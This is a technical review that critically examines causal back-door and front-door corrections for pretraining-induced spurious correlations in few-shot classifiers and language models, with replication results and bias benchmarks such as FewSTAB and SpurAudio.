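For classifiers trained directly on frozen features, the combined adjustment raised accuracy by an average of 3.58 percentage points in 1-shot tasks and 1.15 in 5-shot tasks, across three classifiers, two networks and two datasets. Yue and colleagues take the larger gain in 1-shot tasks as support for their theory that confounding is worse with fewer examples. The best result on miniImageNet came from adding the adjustment to the meta-learning method SIB with the larger network, which reached a then-record 73.51% in 1-shot tasks and 83.21% in 5-shot tasks.

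MAML had the largest average gain, 5.55 points, but it started from a low baseline. On miniImageNet with ResNet-10, adjustment raised its 5-shot accuracy from 70.85% to 76.37%, the same as a linear classifier without adjustment. On tieredImageNet, a larger dataset, adjustment raised MAML's accuracy from 74.02% to 81.04%, about the same as the unadjusted linear classifier's 81.01%.

Yue and colleagues also took networks pretrained on miniImageNet and tested them on photographs of 200 bird species. Adjustment raised the accuracy of the linear classifier with ResNet-10 from 42.25% to 45.14% in 1-shot tasks and from 58.84% to 60.65% in 5-shot tasks. The appendix reports the two kinds of adjustment separately. In the 1-shot bird tasks, feature-wise adjustment alone added 0.05 points to the linear classifier and class-wise adjustment alone added 0.18, but the two together added 2.89. For the nearest-centroid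 classifier, each added about 5 points alone, and combining them added nothing more. Yue and colleagues do not explain why the results differ between the two classifiers.

Some of the linear classifier's gain could come from a different learning rate, because Yue and colleagues used 0.01 without the adjustment and 0.005 with it. The learning rate can't explain the nearest-centroid results, because that classifier doesn't have one.

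### Do the adjusted classifiers look at the animal?

Higher accuracy does not show that a classifier relies less on the background, so Yue and colleagues also used Grad-CAM, which scores each part of an image by its contribution to the prediction. They define their measure loosely, but it seems to be the percentage of pixels scoring above 0.9 that lie inside a box drawn around the object.

For the linear classifier with ResNet-10 on miniImageNet, the combined adjustment raised this percentage from 25.22 to 26.67 in 1-shot tasks and from 29.02 to 29.85 in 5-shot tasks. Across all 72 comparisons in the appendix, the average increase is 0.8 points, and more than half of the increases are below 0.5. Each figure has a confidence interval of almost ±0.4, so most of the individual increases could be due to chance. But all 72 are positive, so there is probably a small real effect.

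Larger gains in accuracy also did not always come with larger increases in attention to the object. In 1-shot tasks on miniImageNet, the nearest-centroid classifier with ResNet-10 gained more than 6 points of accuracy, but its attention to the object rose only from 26.65% to 26.81%. With the larger network on tieredImageNet, its accuracy rose by 3.7 points and its attention to the object by 4.5 points. If the adjustment worked mainly by turning the classifier away from the background, the largest gain in accuracy should have come with a clear increase in attention to the object.

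The results by query hardness are also ambiguous. Yue and colleagues found that the adjustment helped at every level of hardness, including on queries that closely resemble the support set. If the dogs in the support set stand on yellow grass, the grass helps the classifier recognize another dog on yellow grass. A classifier that stopped using the background should gain nothing on that query and might do slightly worse. Improvement on both easy and hard queries looks more like the effect of a generally better classifier than of one that ignores the background.

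### Similar gains without a causal graph

Sharma, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2021) point out in *DoWhy* that developers can check a predictive model by testing it on new data, but that there is no equivalent overall check for a causal estimate. A benchmark score therefore cannot confirm that an algorithm has estimated P(Y | do(X)), though researchers can still check whether something simpler would have produced the same score.

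Averaging is the obvious possible explanation for any gains from feature-wise adjustment. The random subspace method trains several classifiers on different subsets of the features and combines their predictions. *RaSE* (2020) traces it to work on decision trees by Ho (1998). According to *Dissimilarity-based Ensembles for Multiple Instance Learning* (2014), the method is particularly suited to data with few examples and many features. Each classifier has fewer weights to learn, and combining classifiers that make different mistakes can reduce the overall error. *Few-shot Diagnosis of Chest x-rays Using an Ensemble of Random Discriminative Subspaces* (2023) applies a version of the method to few-shot learning without any causal argument.

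The benefit of averaging is easy to calculate in a simple case. If B classifiers have errors with the same variance σ² and a correlation of ρ between any two, the variance of their average is

σ² [ρ + (1 − ρ)/B].

With eight classifiers and a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the average is 0.56σ², a reduction of 44%. A classifier that uses only 64 features may have a larger variance, which would offset some of the benefit. Averaging should help most when the support set is smallest and individual classifiers vary most, so it would also explain the larger gain in 1-shot tasks.

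Class-wise adjustment makes only one prediction, so averaging cannot explain its gains. The formula cannot fully explain them either, at least for the nearest-centroid classifier. The probabilities P(aᵢ | x) add up to 1, so dividing by 64 makes the added features about 1/64 as large as the original ones. They would then contribute about 1/4,096 as much to a squared distance, which could hardly raise accuracy from 55.92% to 61.32%. The experiments presumably rescaled the two halves, and rescaling can improve accuracy on its own.

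In *SimpleShot*, Wang, Chao and colleagues (2019) had already shown how much a nearest-centroid classifier improves when only the features are changed. They subtracted the average features of the pretraining photographs, then scaled each photograph's features to the same length. With ResNet-10 on miniImageNet, accuracy rose from 54.45% to 60.85% in 1-shot tasks and from 76.98% to 78.40% in 5-shot tasks. Yue and colleagues' combined adjustment raised the accuracy of the same kind of classifier from 55.92% to 62.31% in 1-shot tasks and from 76.63% to 78.42% in 5-shot tasks. The two studies probably used the same networks, since Yue and colleagues instruct users of their code to download the pretrained networks from *SimpleShot*. In 1-shot tasks with the larger network, the adjusted classifier was 1.5 points more accurate than the one with rescaled features, so rescaling may not account for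 the whole improvement.

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *From Channel Bias to Feature Redundancy*, found a similar gain from another simple change. They applied the function

φ(λ) = 1 / [ln(1/λ + 1)]^1.3

to every feature λ, which narrows the difference between strong and weak features. With a 12-layer network pretrained on miniImageNet, this raised 5-shot accuracy from 75.9% to 77.5% on new miniImageNet classes and from 59.6% to 61.9% on birds. The combined adjustment gave the linear classifier gains of 1.6 and 1.8 points on the same two tests. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain to a mismatch: pretraining makes some features strong because they mattered for the old classes, and the new task needs others. That is a harmful influence of pretraining too, but correcting it does not require treating pretraining as a common cause.

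Their other main result casts doubt on the equal weights in feature-wise adjustment. In few-shot tasks, using only the most discriminative 1–5% of the features was often at least as accurate as using all of them. That is 5 to 26 of 512 features, so some groups of 64 would contain little but noise and still get one eighth of the weight. *RaSE* raises the same concern about random subspaces in general. The useful features are hard to identify from a few photographs, so Zhang and colleagues estimate each feature's importance from altered copies of the support images and scale down the less important ones.

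Controlled experiments could separate these explanations. For example, one could replace the class averages with random lists of the same length, or compare the feature-wise algorithm with an ordinary ensemble of the same size. To test for reliance on the background, one could change only the background, much as Salman and colleagues did with the yellow square. Yue and colleagues report none of these tests.

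### Replications and later use

An anonymous replication, *Interventional Few-Shot learning for ML Reproducibility Challenge 2020*, reran two of the meta-learning experiments with ResNet-10 on miniImageNet. One used SIB, and the other used MTL, which learns to rescale the layers of a pretrained network.

| Method and task | Published accuracy, without → with adjustment | Replicated accuracy, without → with adjustment |
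|---|---|---|
| SIB, 1-shot | 67.10 → 68.85 | 67.33 → 68.20 |
| SIB, 5-shot | 78.88 → 80.32 | 79.01 → 79.93 |
| MTL, 1-shot | 58.49 → 61.17 | 53.01 → 60.16 |
| MTL, 5-shot | 75.65 → 78.03 | 72.27 → 78.03 |

In the replication, the gain for SIB was between half and two thirds of the published gain. The gain for MTL was more than twice the published one, but only because the unadjusted classifier did much worse than in the original paper, and tuning its settings did not close the gap. The adjustment made training about five times slower. Missing files and configuration errors prevented a rerun of the experiments with MAML and LEO, another meta-learning method. The replication therefore supports the claim that the adjustment improves accuracy, but not the exact size of the gain, and it did not test why accuracy improves.

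Later papers have mostly discussed or borrowed the method without retesting it. *Concept-wise Fine-tuning Matters in Preventing Negative Transfer* (2023) rejects back-door adjustment for its own problem because pretraining datasets are often too large to access and divide into strata. *CausalFSFG* argues that the method does not suit few-shot models for telling apart similar categories, such as bird species, because developers usually train these models from scratch, so they have no pretrained confounder. *The Role of Graph-based MIL and Interventional Training in the Generalization* (2025) uses a method related to class-wise adjustment to classify microscope slides. It clusters the features and treats each cluster's average as a value of the confounder, but states that the causal graph is unknown. Without a graph, there is no reason to think that these averages are the right variables to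 adjust for.

The published tests of the three adjustments use networks pretrained on at most 351 classes, and none seems to cover CLIP or other current models. Feature-wise adjustment would be easy to apply to CLIP, but class-wise adjustment would need a substitute for the pretraining classes, since CLIP has no fixed list of classes to average over.

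## What do other causal accounts say, and how do they correct for pretraining?

Yue and colleagues treat pretrained knowledge as the common cause of a photograph's features and its label. Others place the confounder in the photograph's background, the choice of labelled examples, the fine-tuning data or a second model used as a teacher. Most of their corrections raise accuracy, even though their causal graphs contradict one another.

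### Front-door adjustment through the features

Several accounts use front-door adjustment, which works with an unobserved confounder but needs an intermediate variable that carries the whole effect, like tar in the smoking example. *Revisiting Few-Shot Learning from a Causal Perspective* (Lin and Lai, 2022) uses the features as this variable. Its graph is X → Z → Y, where X is an image, Z its features and Y its label, plus a hidden confounder, such as the background, that affects both X and Y. Pretraining only supplies the network that computes Z. The front-door formula stays the same, with the features in place of tar. Its outer sum runs over features z and its inner sum over images x′.

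Lin and Lai argue that common few-shot methods already approximate this formula. Matching Networks, for example, compares a query with every support example and scores each class by adding up the similarity weights of its examples. This weighted sum takes the place of the inner sum, and the outer sum has a single term because the query has only one list of features. A nearest-centroid classifier sums over class averages instead, and CLIP-Adapter sums over text descriptions of the classes.

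This reinterpretation does not show that the methods remove confounding. Suppose the lion on yellow grass has a similarity of 0.8 to each of five support dogs and 0.5 to each of five support lions. If votes are proportional to similarity, the dogs get 4.0 and the lions 2.5, so the supposedly adjusted classifier still calls the lion a dog. Lin and Lai write that more training examples, such as a cat on grass, could remove the effect of the background, which means the support set needs counterexamples.

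The formula also requires combinations that never occur. The front-door estimate for smoking depends on the smokers who have little tar in their lungs and the non-smokers who have a lot. But a fixed network gives each image only one list of features, so no photograph of a dog has the features of the lion photograph. P(Y | X = x′, Z = z) is therefore undefined for almost every pair in the sum, which violates the positivity condition. A similarity score can replace the missing probability, but no data can confirm that the two are equal.

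Lin and Lai also propose a method that combines CLIP with BLIP, another model pretrained on images and text, so that the outer sum covers more than one representation. With 16 examples per ImageNet class, it reached 72.9% accuracy, compared with 65.3% for the best earlier method they tested. Much of this gain probably comes from the quality of BLIP's network. BLIP used a large vision transformer while CLIP used a ResNet-50, and the gain shrank from 7.6 points to 2.2 when CLIP also used a vision transformer. On photographs of aircraft, which BLIP could hardly recognise without labelled examples (5.5% accuracy), the combined method was 1.6 points worse than the earlier method.

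### The pretraining dataset as the confounder

*Concept-wise Fine-tuning Matters in Preventing Negative Transfer* also uses front-door adjustment, because its confounder is the pretraining dataset, Dᵖ, which it describes as too large to divide into strata. In its causal graph, the dataset affects the label Y both through the features F (Dᵖ → F → Y) and directly (Dᵖ → Y).

The paper illustrates the problem with a bird photograph that is blurred except for a few patches. With only the head and tail visible, a model trained from scratch, a linear probe and a fully fine-tuned model all classify the species correctly. Uncovering a patch with a bird feeder changes the predictions of the two pretrained models but not of the one trained from scratch. The paper attributes this to a correlation between heads and feeders in the pretraining images of another bird class. This is only one photograph, but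 the comparison is well designed because it changes one part of the image and includes a model without pretraining.

The correction treats patches of the features as the intermediate variable. One attention module, a small network that learns which parts of its input to emphasise, estimates the average over patches. A second estimates the average over inputs. The front-door formula takes this average over other images, but the module computes it from the features of the same image. Averaging over other images blocks the back-door path, so the algorithm omits the step that is supposed to remove the confounding.

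An additional loss term limits how much information the resulting features, Ẑ, carry about F. The paper justifies it with the inequality

I(Ẑ; Dᵖ) ≤ I(Ẑ; F) − I(F; Y),

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. Reducing I(Ẑ; F) would then reduce what the features reveal about the pretraining data. But the proof assumes that the label is independent of the pretraining dataset, whereas the graph has an arrow from one to the other. Without that arrow, the dataset would not be a confounder. And if there is only one pretraining dataset, the left side is zero from the start, because nothing can carry information about a constant.

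The paper combines this correction with a separate loss that strengthens rare features, meaning those the model learned poorly in pretraining. The table shows percentage accuracy on 200 bird species and on car models, using all the training data.

| Training | Birds | Cars |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 82.93 | 88.47 |
| With causal correction | 84.21 | 91.84 |
| With rare-feature loss | 84.86 | 92.66 |
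| With both | 85.02 | 92.90 |

The causal correction helps on its own but adds little when combined with the rare-feature loss. It adds more when labels are scarce. With 15% of the bird photographs, or four to five per species, adding it to the rare-feature loss raised accuracy from 58.2% to 60.7%. Inherited correlations may well do more harm when labels are scarce, but limiting the information in the features also reduces overfitting, which would produce the same pattern.

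### The same correction without pretraining

*CausalFSFG* applies front-door adjustment to networks that start from random weights and train on other species or models before the test. Its confounder combines the full dataset, the small subset given to the network, and the nature of the classes, which look alike but each vary a lot internally. The features are again the intermediate variable. One module mixes features from four depths of the network, and another emphasises informative regions and reconstructs each query from the support images.

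With a four-layer network, the method reached 81.9% accuracy on 5-way 1-shot bird classification, compared with 79.1% for the best earlier method and 64.8% for a version without the two modules. So a front-door correction can raise accuracy when there is no general pretraining to correct for. Mixing features from several depths would probably help even without a confounder.

Some work on large pretrained vision models also treats factors other than pretraining as the confounders. *Bridge* (2026), which uses front-door adjustment to make such models work in unfamiliar settings, lists background, illumination, texture and context. It argues that these may dominate a model's predictions when samples are limited.

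### A pretrained teacher as a source of bias

In *Disentangle and Remerge*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) study few-shot object detection, in which a model must find the objects in a picture as well as label them. They use knowledge distillation to train the detector to match the class probabilities of a teacher model that draws on CLIP's knowledge of text. The detector also learns the teacher's mistakes. When the teacher used Word2Vec, an older method of representing words, distillation made the detector worse.

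In Li and colleagues' graph, the image X affects the label Y both directly and through K, the knowledge needed to classify objects in this task. The teacher's general knowledge, P, affects Y through K and F, the knowledge of how to tell objects from background. K is therefore a collider between X and P. Li and colleagues argue that a task with a fixed set of classes holds K fixed, which opens the path X → K ← P → F → Y. They propose blocking this path by adjusting for F, which they regard as observable because many tasks share it.

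But a detector with one teacher, like a classifier with one pretrained network, has only one value of P, so this path cannot bias it.

The algorithm also follows only loosely from the graph. Li and colleagues replace a probability in the back-door formula with a distillation loss, which is not a probability. They split this loss into four parts and delete the one that compares how strongly the teacher and the detector favour the correct class over all the others. They call this part the confounder, but part of a loss function is not a common cause of the image and its label.

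Their experiments separate the effect of this deletion from the effect of having a teacher. The table gives average precision on new classes in MS-COCO. Average precision is a score out of 100 that is higher when a detector finds more objects and makes fewer false detections.

| Training | 1-shot | 5-shot | 30-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 6.77 | 15.22 | 21.63 |
| Ordinary distillation | 7.69 | 15.82 | 21.84 |
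| All four parts, weighted separately | 8.05 | 16.34 | 21.67 |
| Same, without the "confounder" | 8.29 | 16.43 | 21.82 |

In the 1-shot task, deleting the supposed confounder accounts for 0.24 points of the 1.52-point gain. Over ten runs with different examples, the full method beat a detector without a teacher by 1.3 points in 1-shot tasks but did 1.0 point worse with 30 examples per class. A pretrained teacher therefore seems to help when labels are scarce but hurt performance when there are more of them.

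### Pretraining as part of the remedy

*Causal Fine-Tuning under Latent Confounded Shift* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) places the hidden confounder in the fine-tuning data. For example, if most Amazon reviews in a training set are positive, a fine-tuned model may learn to treat the word "Amazon" as a sign of a positive review, and then fail on data where most Amazon reviews are negative. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) also places the confounding in the fine-tuning data.

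In the basic graph of Yu and colleagues, a hidden variable U affects both the text X and the label Y, X affects Y, and the influence of U on X may change after training. These assumptions do not suffice to calculate P(Y | do(X)), so they divide the text into a stable part, C, and low-level cues, Φ, such as particular words. They assume that Φ affects the label only through C. The pretrained model helps to find C. During fine-tuning, they keep a frozen copy of it and train C to be the same whether they compute it from the frozen model or the fine-tuned one. A second term in the loss keeps C from collapsing to a constant. The corrected prediction is

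P(y | do(x)) = Σ_x′ P(y | C(x), Φ(x′)) P(x′).

In practice, the algorithm combines the stable part of one review with the low-level cues of other reviews in the same training batch, and averages the predictions over 20 shuffles. With photographs, this would mean showing the animal from one photograph against the backgrounds of others. Unlike the features of a whole image, C and Φ can occur in new combinations, but the model can learn what those combinations mean only if the training data include some counterexamples.

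Yu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on 5,000 reviews per class and attached strings such as "amazon.xxx" to common words. The strings matched the label in 90% of training reviews but in as few as 10% of test reviews. At 10%, ordinary full fine-tuning had an F1 score of 37.8 out of 100, compared with 49.2 for the causal method. Removing the averaging step while still using both C and Φ lowered the causal method's score to 15.1. Replacing the frozen copy with a second copy of the fine-tuned view lowered it to 37.2, which supports their claim that the method depends on a difference between the frozen and fine-tuned views.

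Averaging the model's weights from several points in training, which requires no causal graph, did almost as well as the causal method, scoring 47.4. In another experiment, on Yelp reviews with meaningless suffixes, weight averaging scored 62.9 and the causal method 58.4. The causal method was slightly ahead on Amazon reviews with much stronger injected noise.

This method cannot remove a bias the pretrained model already has. If the frozen and fine-tuned models both associate lions with savannah, that association is stable across the two and can become part of C. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their method reduces to ordinary fine-tuning when the pretraining and fine-tuning data share spurious variation. The strings in their experiments were artificial, so BERT had probably learned nothing about them in pretraining.

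### Replacing the words

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* (Gui and Ji, 2025) addresses correlations that language models inherit from pretraining. Gui and Ji assume that a reasoning problem arises as E → X ← S → Y. The prompt X depends on the events it mentions, E, and on its logical structure, S, but only the structure determines the answer, Y. X is a collider, so a biased selection of text can make events and logic correlate in the pretraining data. A model might then learn that statements about smoking and cancer are usually true, whatever the premises. In their causal graph for using the pretrained model, Gui and Ji represent these inherited correlations as an unobserved confounder, U, of events and answers.

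U is a questionable confounder because a model's weights do not determine which events appear in a new problem. If a researcher assigns the events at random, the events and the correct answer have no common cause, but the model may still answer according to associations learned in pretraining. U therefore describes the model's pretraining prior.

The correction does not depend on U being a confounder, because the model that answers the problems never sees the words for the events and so cannot rely on them. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini identifies the events in each problem and replaces them with placeholders, which the algorithm turns into random capital letters. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, learns from the altered problems and then answers new problems altered in the same way. The procedure requires GPT-4o-mini to identify events without bias, and it suits only problems in which the events are irrelevant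 to the answer.

Gui and Ji tested it on PrOntoQA, a set of yes-or-no deduction problems. One version agrees with common sense, and an "anti-sense" version swaps the events so that it does not. Before any fine-tuning, GPT-4o scored 85% on the first and 67% on the second, which suggests a bias inherited from pretraining. The table shows Qwen's accuracy after fine-tuning on common-sense problems, with answers but no reasoning steps.

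| Training data | Common-sense problems | Anti-sense problems |
|---|---|---|
| 100 examples, original words | 99.75% | 61.50% |
| 100 examples, random letters | 89.00% | 83.75% |
| 90% of the dataset, original words | 100.00% | 58.00% |
| 90% of the dataset, random letters | 99.25% | 91.50% |

Adding more examples with the original words did not help on anti-sense problems, as expected if the examples include no counterexamples. Replacing the words helped even with 100 examples. Gui and Ji state that performance on common-sense problems drops by no more than 3%, but with 100 examples it dropped by almost 11 points.

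GPT-4o scored about 56% on both versions of CLadder, a set of causal reasoning questions, so there was little sign of inherited bias. Random letters still helped Qwen, whose accuracy on the common-sense questions after fine-tuning on 100 examples with reasoning steps was 76.0% with letters and 68.0% with the original words. Part of the benefit may therefore come from making the problems easier to parse.

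*Vernier* (2026) develops a similar idea but keeps the original wording as well. It trains a model on two versions of each causal problem, one with its usual words and one without them. The loss rewards correct answers to both and penalises differences between the two distributions over possible answers:

L = α [L_task(P₀) + L_task(P₁)] + β L_cons(P₀, P₁).

Here P₀ and P₁ are the two versions, and α and β set the balance between correctness and consistency. Comparing only the answers does not stop the model from representing the two wordings differently.

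Other methods apply front-door adjustment through the prompt, without changing the model's weights. In *The Knowledge Alignment Problem* (2023), the confounder is the model's pretrained knowledge and the intermediate variable is text retrieved from an outside source. According to the paper, this fails if the retrieval system also relies on co-occurrence, for example by associating nurses with women. *Unbiased Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Debiasing Large Language Models via Adaptive Causal Prompting with Sketch-of-Thought* (2026) use a conditional version of the front-door criterion. This version allows the question and the intermediate variable to have a common cause, as long as observed variables block the path it creates between them. In both papers, external knowledge serves as those variables.

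Written reasoning could also serve as the intermediate variable, but only if it carries the whole effect of the question on the answer. Gui and Ji point out that this condition often fails, because a model still relies heavily on the original prompt when it writes its answer. Even so, asking GPT-4o to reason step by step raised its accuracy from 67% to 80% on anti-sense problems, but only from 85% to 86.5% on common-sense problems.

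### Six accounts of the confounder

The table compares the main accounts. Each result is relative to a baseline from the same paper, and the tasks differ too much to rank the methods.

| Account | Confounder | What one must observe | Correction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and Lai | Hidden factors such as background | Features that carry the whole effect | Front-door: similarity votes, two pretrained models | ImageNet, 16-shot: 65.3% → 72.9% |
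| *Concept-wise Fine-tuning Matters in Preventing Negative Transfer* | Pretraining dataset | Patches of the features | Front-door: attention and a limit on information | Birds, all data: 82.9% → 84.2% |
| *CausalFSFG* | Full dataset, selected examples and nature of the classes | Features that carry the whole effect | Front-door: features from several depths, reconstruction | Birds, 1-shot: 79.1% → 81.9% |
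| Li and colleagues | Teacher's knowledge | Knowledge of objects and background | Back-door: delete part of the distillation loss | MS-COCO, 1-shot: 4.8 → 6.1 |
| Yu and colleagues | Hidden cause in the fine-tuning data | A frozen and a fine-tuned view of each text | Front-door style: swap low-level cues | Reviews with reversed cue: 37.8 → 49.2 |
| Gui and Ji | Correlations inherited from pretraining | Events in the prompt | Replace events with random letters | Anti-sense problems, 100 examples: 61.5% → 83.8% |

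Some of these differences are harmless, since a logic problem and a photograph of a lion can have different confounders, but others are real disagreements. The first three accounts all concern image classification and use the same kind of correction, but only one of them includes pretraining in the confounder. The accounts also disagree about the direction of causation. Yu and colleagues treat the text as a cause of the label, whereas Gui and Ji treat the prompt and the answer as effects of a logical structure.

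### Why good accuracy cannot decide between graphs

Different causal graphs can produce exactly the same data. Suppose half of a collection's photographs show savannah and half show lawns, and 90% of the savannah photographs are labelled "lion" and 90% of the lawn photographs "dog". The background may have caused the label, because careless annotators went by it. Or the place where each photograph was taken may have influenced both the animal and the background, and the label followed the animal. A classifier that looks only at the background scores 90% in either case. The two explanations predict different scores only if someone gives each photograph a random background before it is labelled. Careless annotators would go by the new background, so the classifier would still score 90%. If the label follows the animal, the score would drop to 50%.

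Removing confounding should not be expected to raise accuracy when the test data come from the same source as the training data. In that case, no classifier is more accurate than one that picks the label with the highest P(Y | X), so replacing this probability with the exact P(Y | do(X)) could only leave accuracy unchanged or lower it. A correction can still raise accuracy if it improves an estimate based on few examples, or if the queries differ systematically from the support set, but a benchmark score does not show which of these happened.

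It is more informative when accuracy falls on familiar data and rises when the correlation reverses. Replacing words with letters had this effect on PrOntoQA. The method of Yu and colleagues had a smaller effect of the same kind, losing 0.8 points when the strings matched the label as often as in training. This pattern shows that a model relies less on the spurious feature, but it does not identify the causal graph. Yu and colleagues built test data to violate their graph, and their method still helped. They describe the graph as a guide to designing the training objective and do not claim that language literally follows it.

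### Which assumptions experiments could test

The most direct test of a claim about pretraining is to pretrain two models on datasets that differ in only one correlation. For example, most lions would appear on savannah in one dataset, and equally often on savannah and lawns in the other. Everything else would stay the same, including the number of lions and of savannah pictures. Researchers would adapt both models to the same support sets, then change only the backgrounds of the queries. They would need several training runs per dataset to distinguish the effect of the correlation from chance.

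Suppose that, after ordinary adaptation, a savannah background makes the first model 30 percentage points more likely to answer "lion" and the second 10 points more likely. The planted correlation accounts for the 20-point difference. A correction for pretraining should shrink this difference. If it only reduces the 10 points that both models share, it is correcting something else, such as a correlation in the support set. Salman and colleagues built such pairs to measure inherited bias, and the same pairs could also test the corrections.

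The accounts predict different results for such an experiment. If the pretraining dataset is the problem, as *Concept-wise Fine-tuning Matters in Preventing Negative Transfer* holds, its correction should help the first model more than the second. The method of Yu and colleagues should help the second model more when the support set also links lions to savannah, because only that model would provide a view without the link. In the method of Li and colleagues, the two models could act as teachers, and deleting the supposed confounder should matter more with the biased one. To test the account of Gui and Ji, one could pretrain two small language models, one on ordinary text and one on text in which events are shuffled between arguments of the same logical form. The gap between common-sense and anti-sense problems should be smaller for the model trained on shuffled text.

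Some assumptions are fairly easy to test. To check whether a question affects the answer only through the written reasoning, researchers can keep the reasoning fixed, change the question and see whether the answer changes. To check whether a model identifies events without bias, they can compare its error rates on common-sense and anti-sense problems. The assumption that no hidden cause links two variables is harder to test. Researchers can rarely detect such a cause from observational data, so they must either assign one of the variables at random or use what they know about how the data arose to justify leaving the arrow out of the causal graph.

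## Does the bias come from pretraining or from the labelled examples?

A classifier that mistakes a lion on yellow grass for a dog may have inherited the mistake from pretraining or learned it from its ten labelled photographs. Several benchmarks measure how much few-shot classifiers rely on context, but most place the spurious correlation in the support set, so a poor score alone does not show that pretraining is at fault. Stronger evidence comes from swapping parts of a classifier, comparing a model before and after it is given labelled examples, and varying the pretraining data.

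### Support sets built to mislead

Zheng and colleagues built FewSTAB, a benchmark that turns existing image collections into misleading few-shot tasks. It constructs each task as follows:

1. A captioning model describes every test image, and each noun or adjective in the captions counts as an attribute.
2. The program draws five classes at random and gives each one a different spurious attribute, such as "water" for lions.
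3. It fills the support set with images that show their own class's attribute and none of the other four.
4. It picks queries that lack their own class's attribute but show one from another class. If there are too few of these, it requires only that their own attribute is missing.
5. Among the candidates, it prefers images with few other common attributes, which might offer a different shortcut.

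A classifier that learned to predict "lion" from water will fail on images of lions away from water. Yue and colleagues' hardness score compares whole images, whereas FewSTAB controls a named attribute.

The benchmark's main measure is worst-class accuracy:

wAcc = (1/T) Σ_t min_c M_c(t),

where M_c(t) is the accuracy on class c in task t and T is the number of tasks. If a classifier scores 90%, 80%, 80%, 70% and 20% on the five classes of a task, its average is 68% but the task counts as 20%. With 15 queries per class, random guessing gives a worst-class accuracy of about 9%.

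Zheng and colleagues trained the same 12-layer network with ten few-shot methods. The table shows worst-class accuracy in percent, averaged over the ten methods, on ordinary random tasks and on FewSTAB tasks.

| Dataset | Random, 1-shot | FewSTAB, 1-shot | Random, 5-shot | FewSTAB, 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniImageNet | 22.3 | 15.1 | 43.9 | 28.8 |
| tieredImageNet | 27.9 | 15.6 | 52.0 | 25.9 |
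| CUB-200 (birds) | 35.7 | 26.5 | 58.9 | 44.1 |

Every method did worse on the FewSTAB tasks, on every dataset and with both shot counts, by 1.9 to 33.2 percentage points. A small drop does not always mean that a method is robust. BOIL, a meta-learning method, had most of the smallest drops, but its worst-class accuracy on the two ImageNet datasets was below 19% even in random tasks, so it had little room to fall.

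The drop is larger in 5-shot tasks, which Zheng and colleagues interpret as a higher degree of spurious bias. Five lion photographs that all contain water do give a model more reason to associate water with lions than one does. But accuracy in random tasks is also higher with five shots. As a share of that accuracy, the average drop hardly changes, going from 32% to 34% on miniImageNet, from 44% to 50% on tieredImageNet and from 26% to 25% on the birds.

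Results on 5-shot miniImageNet tasks suggest that the attributes mislead the classifiers, and not just that the selected queries are harder to recognise. The average drop was 5.1 points when the queries only lacked their own class's attribute. It rose to 13.3 points when they also showed another class's attribute, and to 15.0 with the final selection step. FewSTAB's random tasks differ in both their support images and their queries, so a firmer test would give the same queries to classifiers trained on random support sets.

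The ten methods ranked almost the same on both kinds of task, with rank correlations between 0.90 and 1.00. So the benchmark gives little reason to think that some methods are much more robust than their general accuracy suggests.

FewSTAB also reveals little about pretraining. Its test classes are new to the network, and the attribute paired with each class changes from task to task. The network cannot have learned all these pairings in pretraining, so the misleading rule must come from the support set, while pretraining supplies only the features that respond to water.

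### Sounds with interchangeable backgrounds

Backgrounds are easier to control in audio, because researchers can lay one recording over another. Abu Ayoub, Tukan and Mualem (2026), in *SpurAudio*, combined 38 classes of foreground sound with four unrelated backgrounds each. A pig, for example, comes with church bells, an idling engine, rain or a siren. The mixed signal is

x_mix(t) = x_fg(t) + α · 10^((L_fg − L_bg − 8)/20) · x_bg(t),

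where x_fg and x_bg are the foreground and background signals and L_fg and L_bg are their loudness in decibels. With α = 1, the background is 8 decibels quieter than the foreground. Annotators checked 50,116 mixtures and kept 16,378 five-second clips. Eight of the 38 classes appear only in the test.

In a matched task, the support clips and queries of a class have the same set of backgrounds. In a shifted task, the pairings of class and background change, so a query may have a background that appeared with a different class in the support set. The gap in accuracy between matched and shifted tasks measures reliance on the background.

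The table shows the results for R2D2, a meta-learning method that fits a new linear classifier to the features in each task.

| Network | Shots | Matched | Shifted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four layers | 1 | 53.09% | 51.87% | 1.21 |
| Four layers | 5 | 72.64% | 67.19% | 5.45 |
| ResNet-12 | 1 | 59.36% | 55.63% | 3.74 |
| ResNet-12 | 5 | 79.59% | 66.21% | 13.38 |

The gap of 1.21 points could easily be due to chance, since the matched accuracy had a standard deviation of 6 points across three training runs. But the gap also widened for most of the other methods. METAL was one of the few exceptions, and its gap with the four-layer network narrowed from 4.56 to 4.21 points.

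Abu Ayoub and colleagues suggest that additional examples reinforce the model's dependence on the background, but the design of the tasks may offer a simpler explanation. If each clip in a matched task has one of its class's four backgrounds at random, a single support clip shares a query's background 25% of the time. With five clips, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (3/4)⁵, or 76%. More examples therefore make the background more useful in matched tasks, even if the classifier still compares clips in the same way. With ten clips the chance is 94%, so this effect should level off, and they did find that the gap stops growing after a certain number of shots.

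More examples still helped in shifted tasks, where R2D2 gained 15 points with the four-layer network. When the gap widened, shifted accuracy rose, but by less than matched accuracy.

Abu Ayoub and colleagues also tested queries without any background. Accuracy was higher than in shifted tasks but lower than in matched ones. Apparently, a familiar background raises accuracy and a misleading one lowers it.

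### Swapping encoders and classifier heads

A few-shot classifier has an encoder, which computes features, and a head, which uses the support set to turn those features into labels. If the bias came only from the encoder, changing the head should make little difference. Abu Ayoub and colleagues combined several large, frozen pretrained encoders with 11 heads. The table shows the gap in 5-shot tasks, in percentage points, for four of the heads. ProtoNet is a nearest-centroid classifier, Baseline++ compares only the direction of the features, Hela-VFA compares distributions of features, and Proto-LP classifies all the queries together by spreading labels between similar clips.

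| Head | CLAP | AudioMAE | AST | Qwen2-Audio-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoNet | 8.3 | 13.0 | 8.5 | 9.7 |
| Baseline++ | 8.7 | 12.2 | 9.1 | 10.4 |
| Hela-VFA | 13.7 | 18.6 | 17.2 | 14.6 |
| Proto-LP | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 1.5 |

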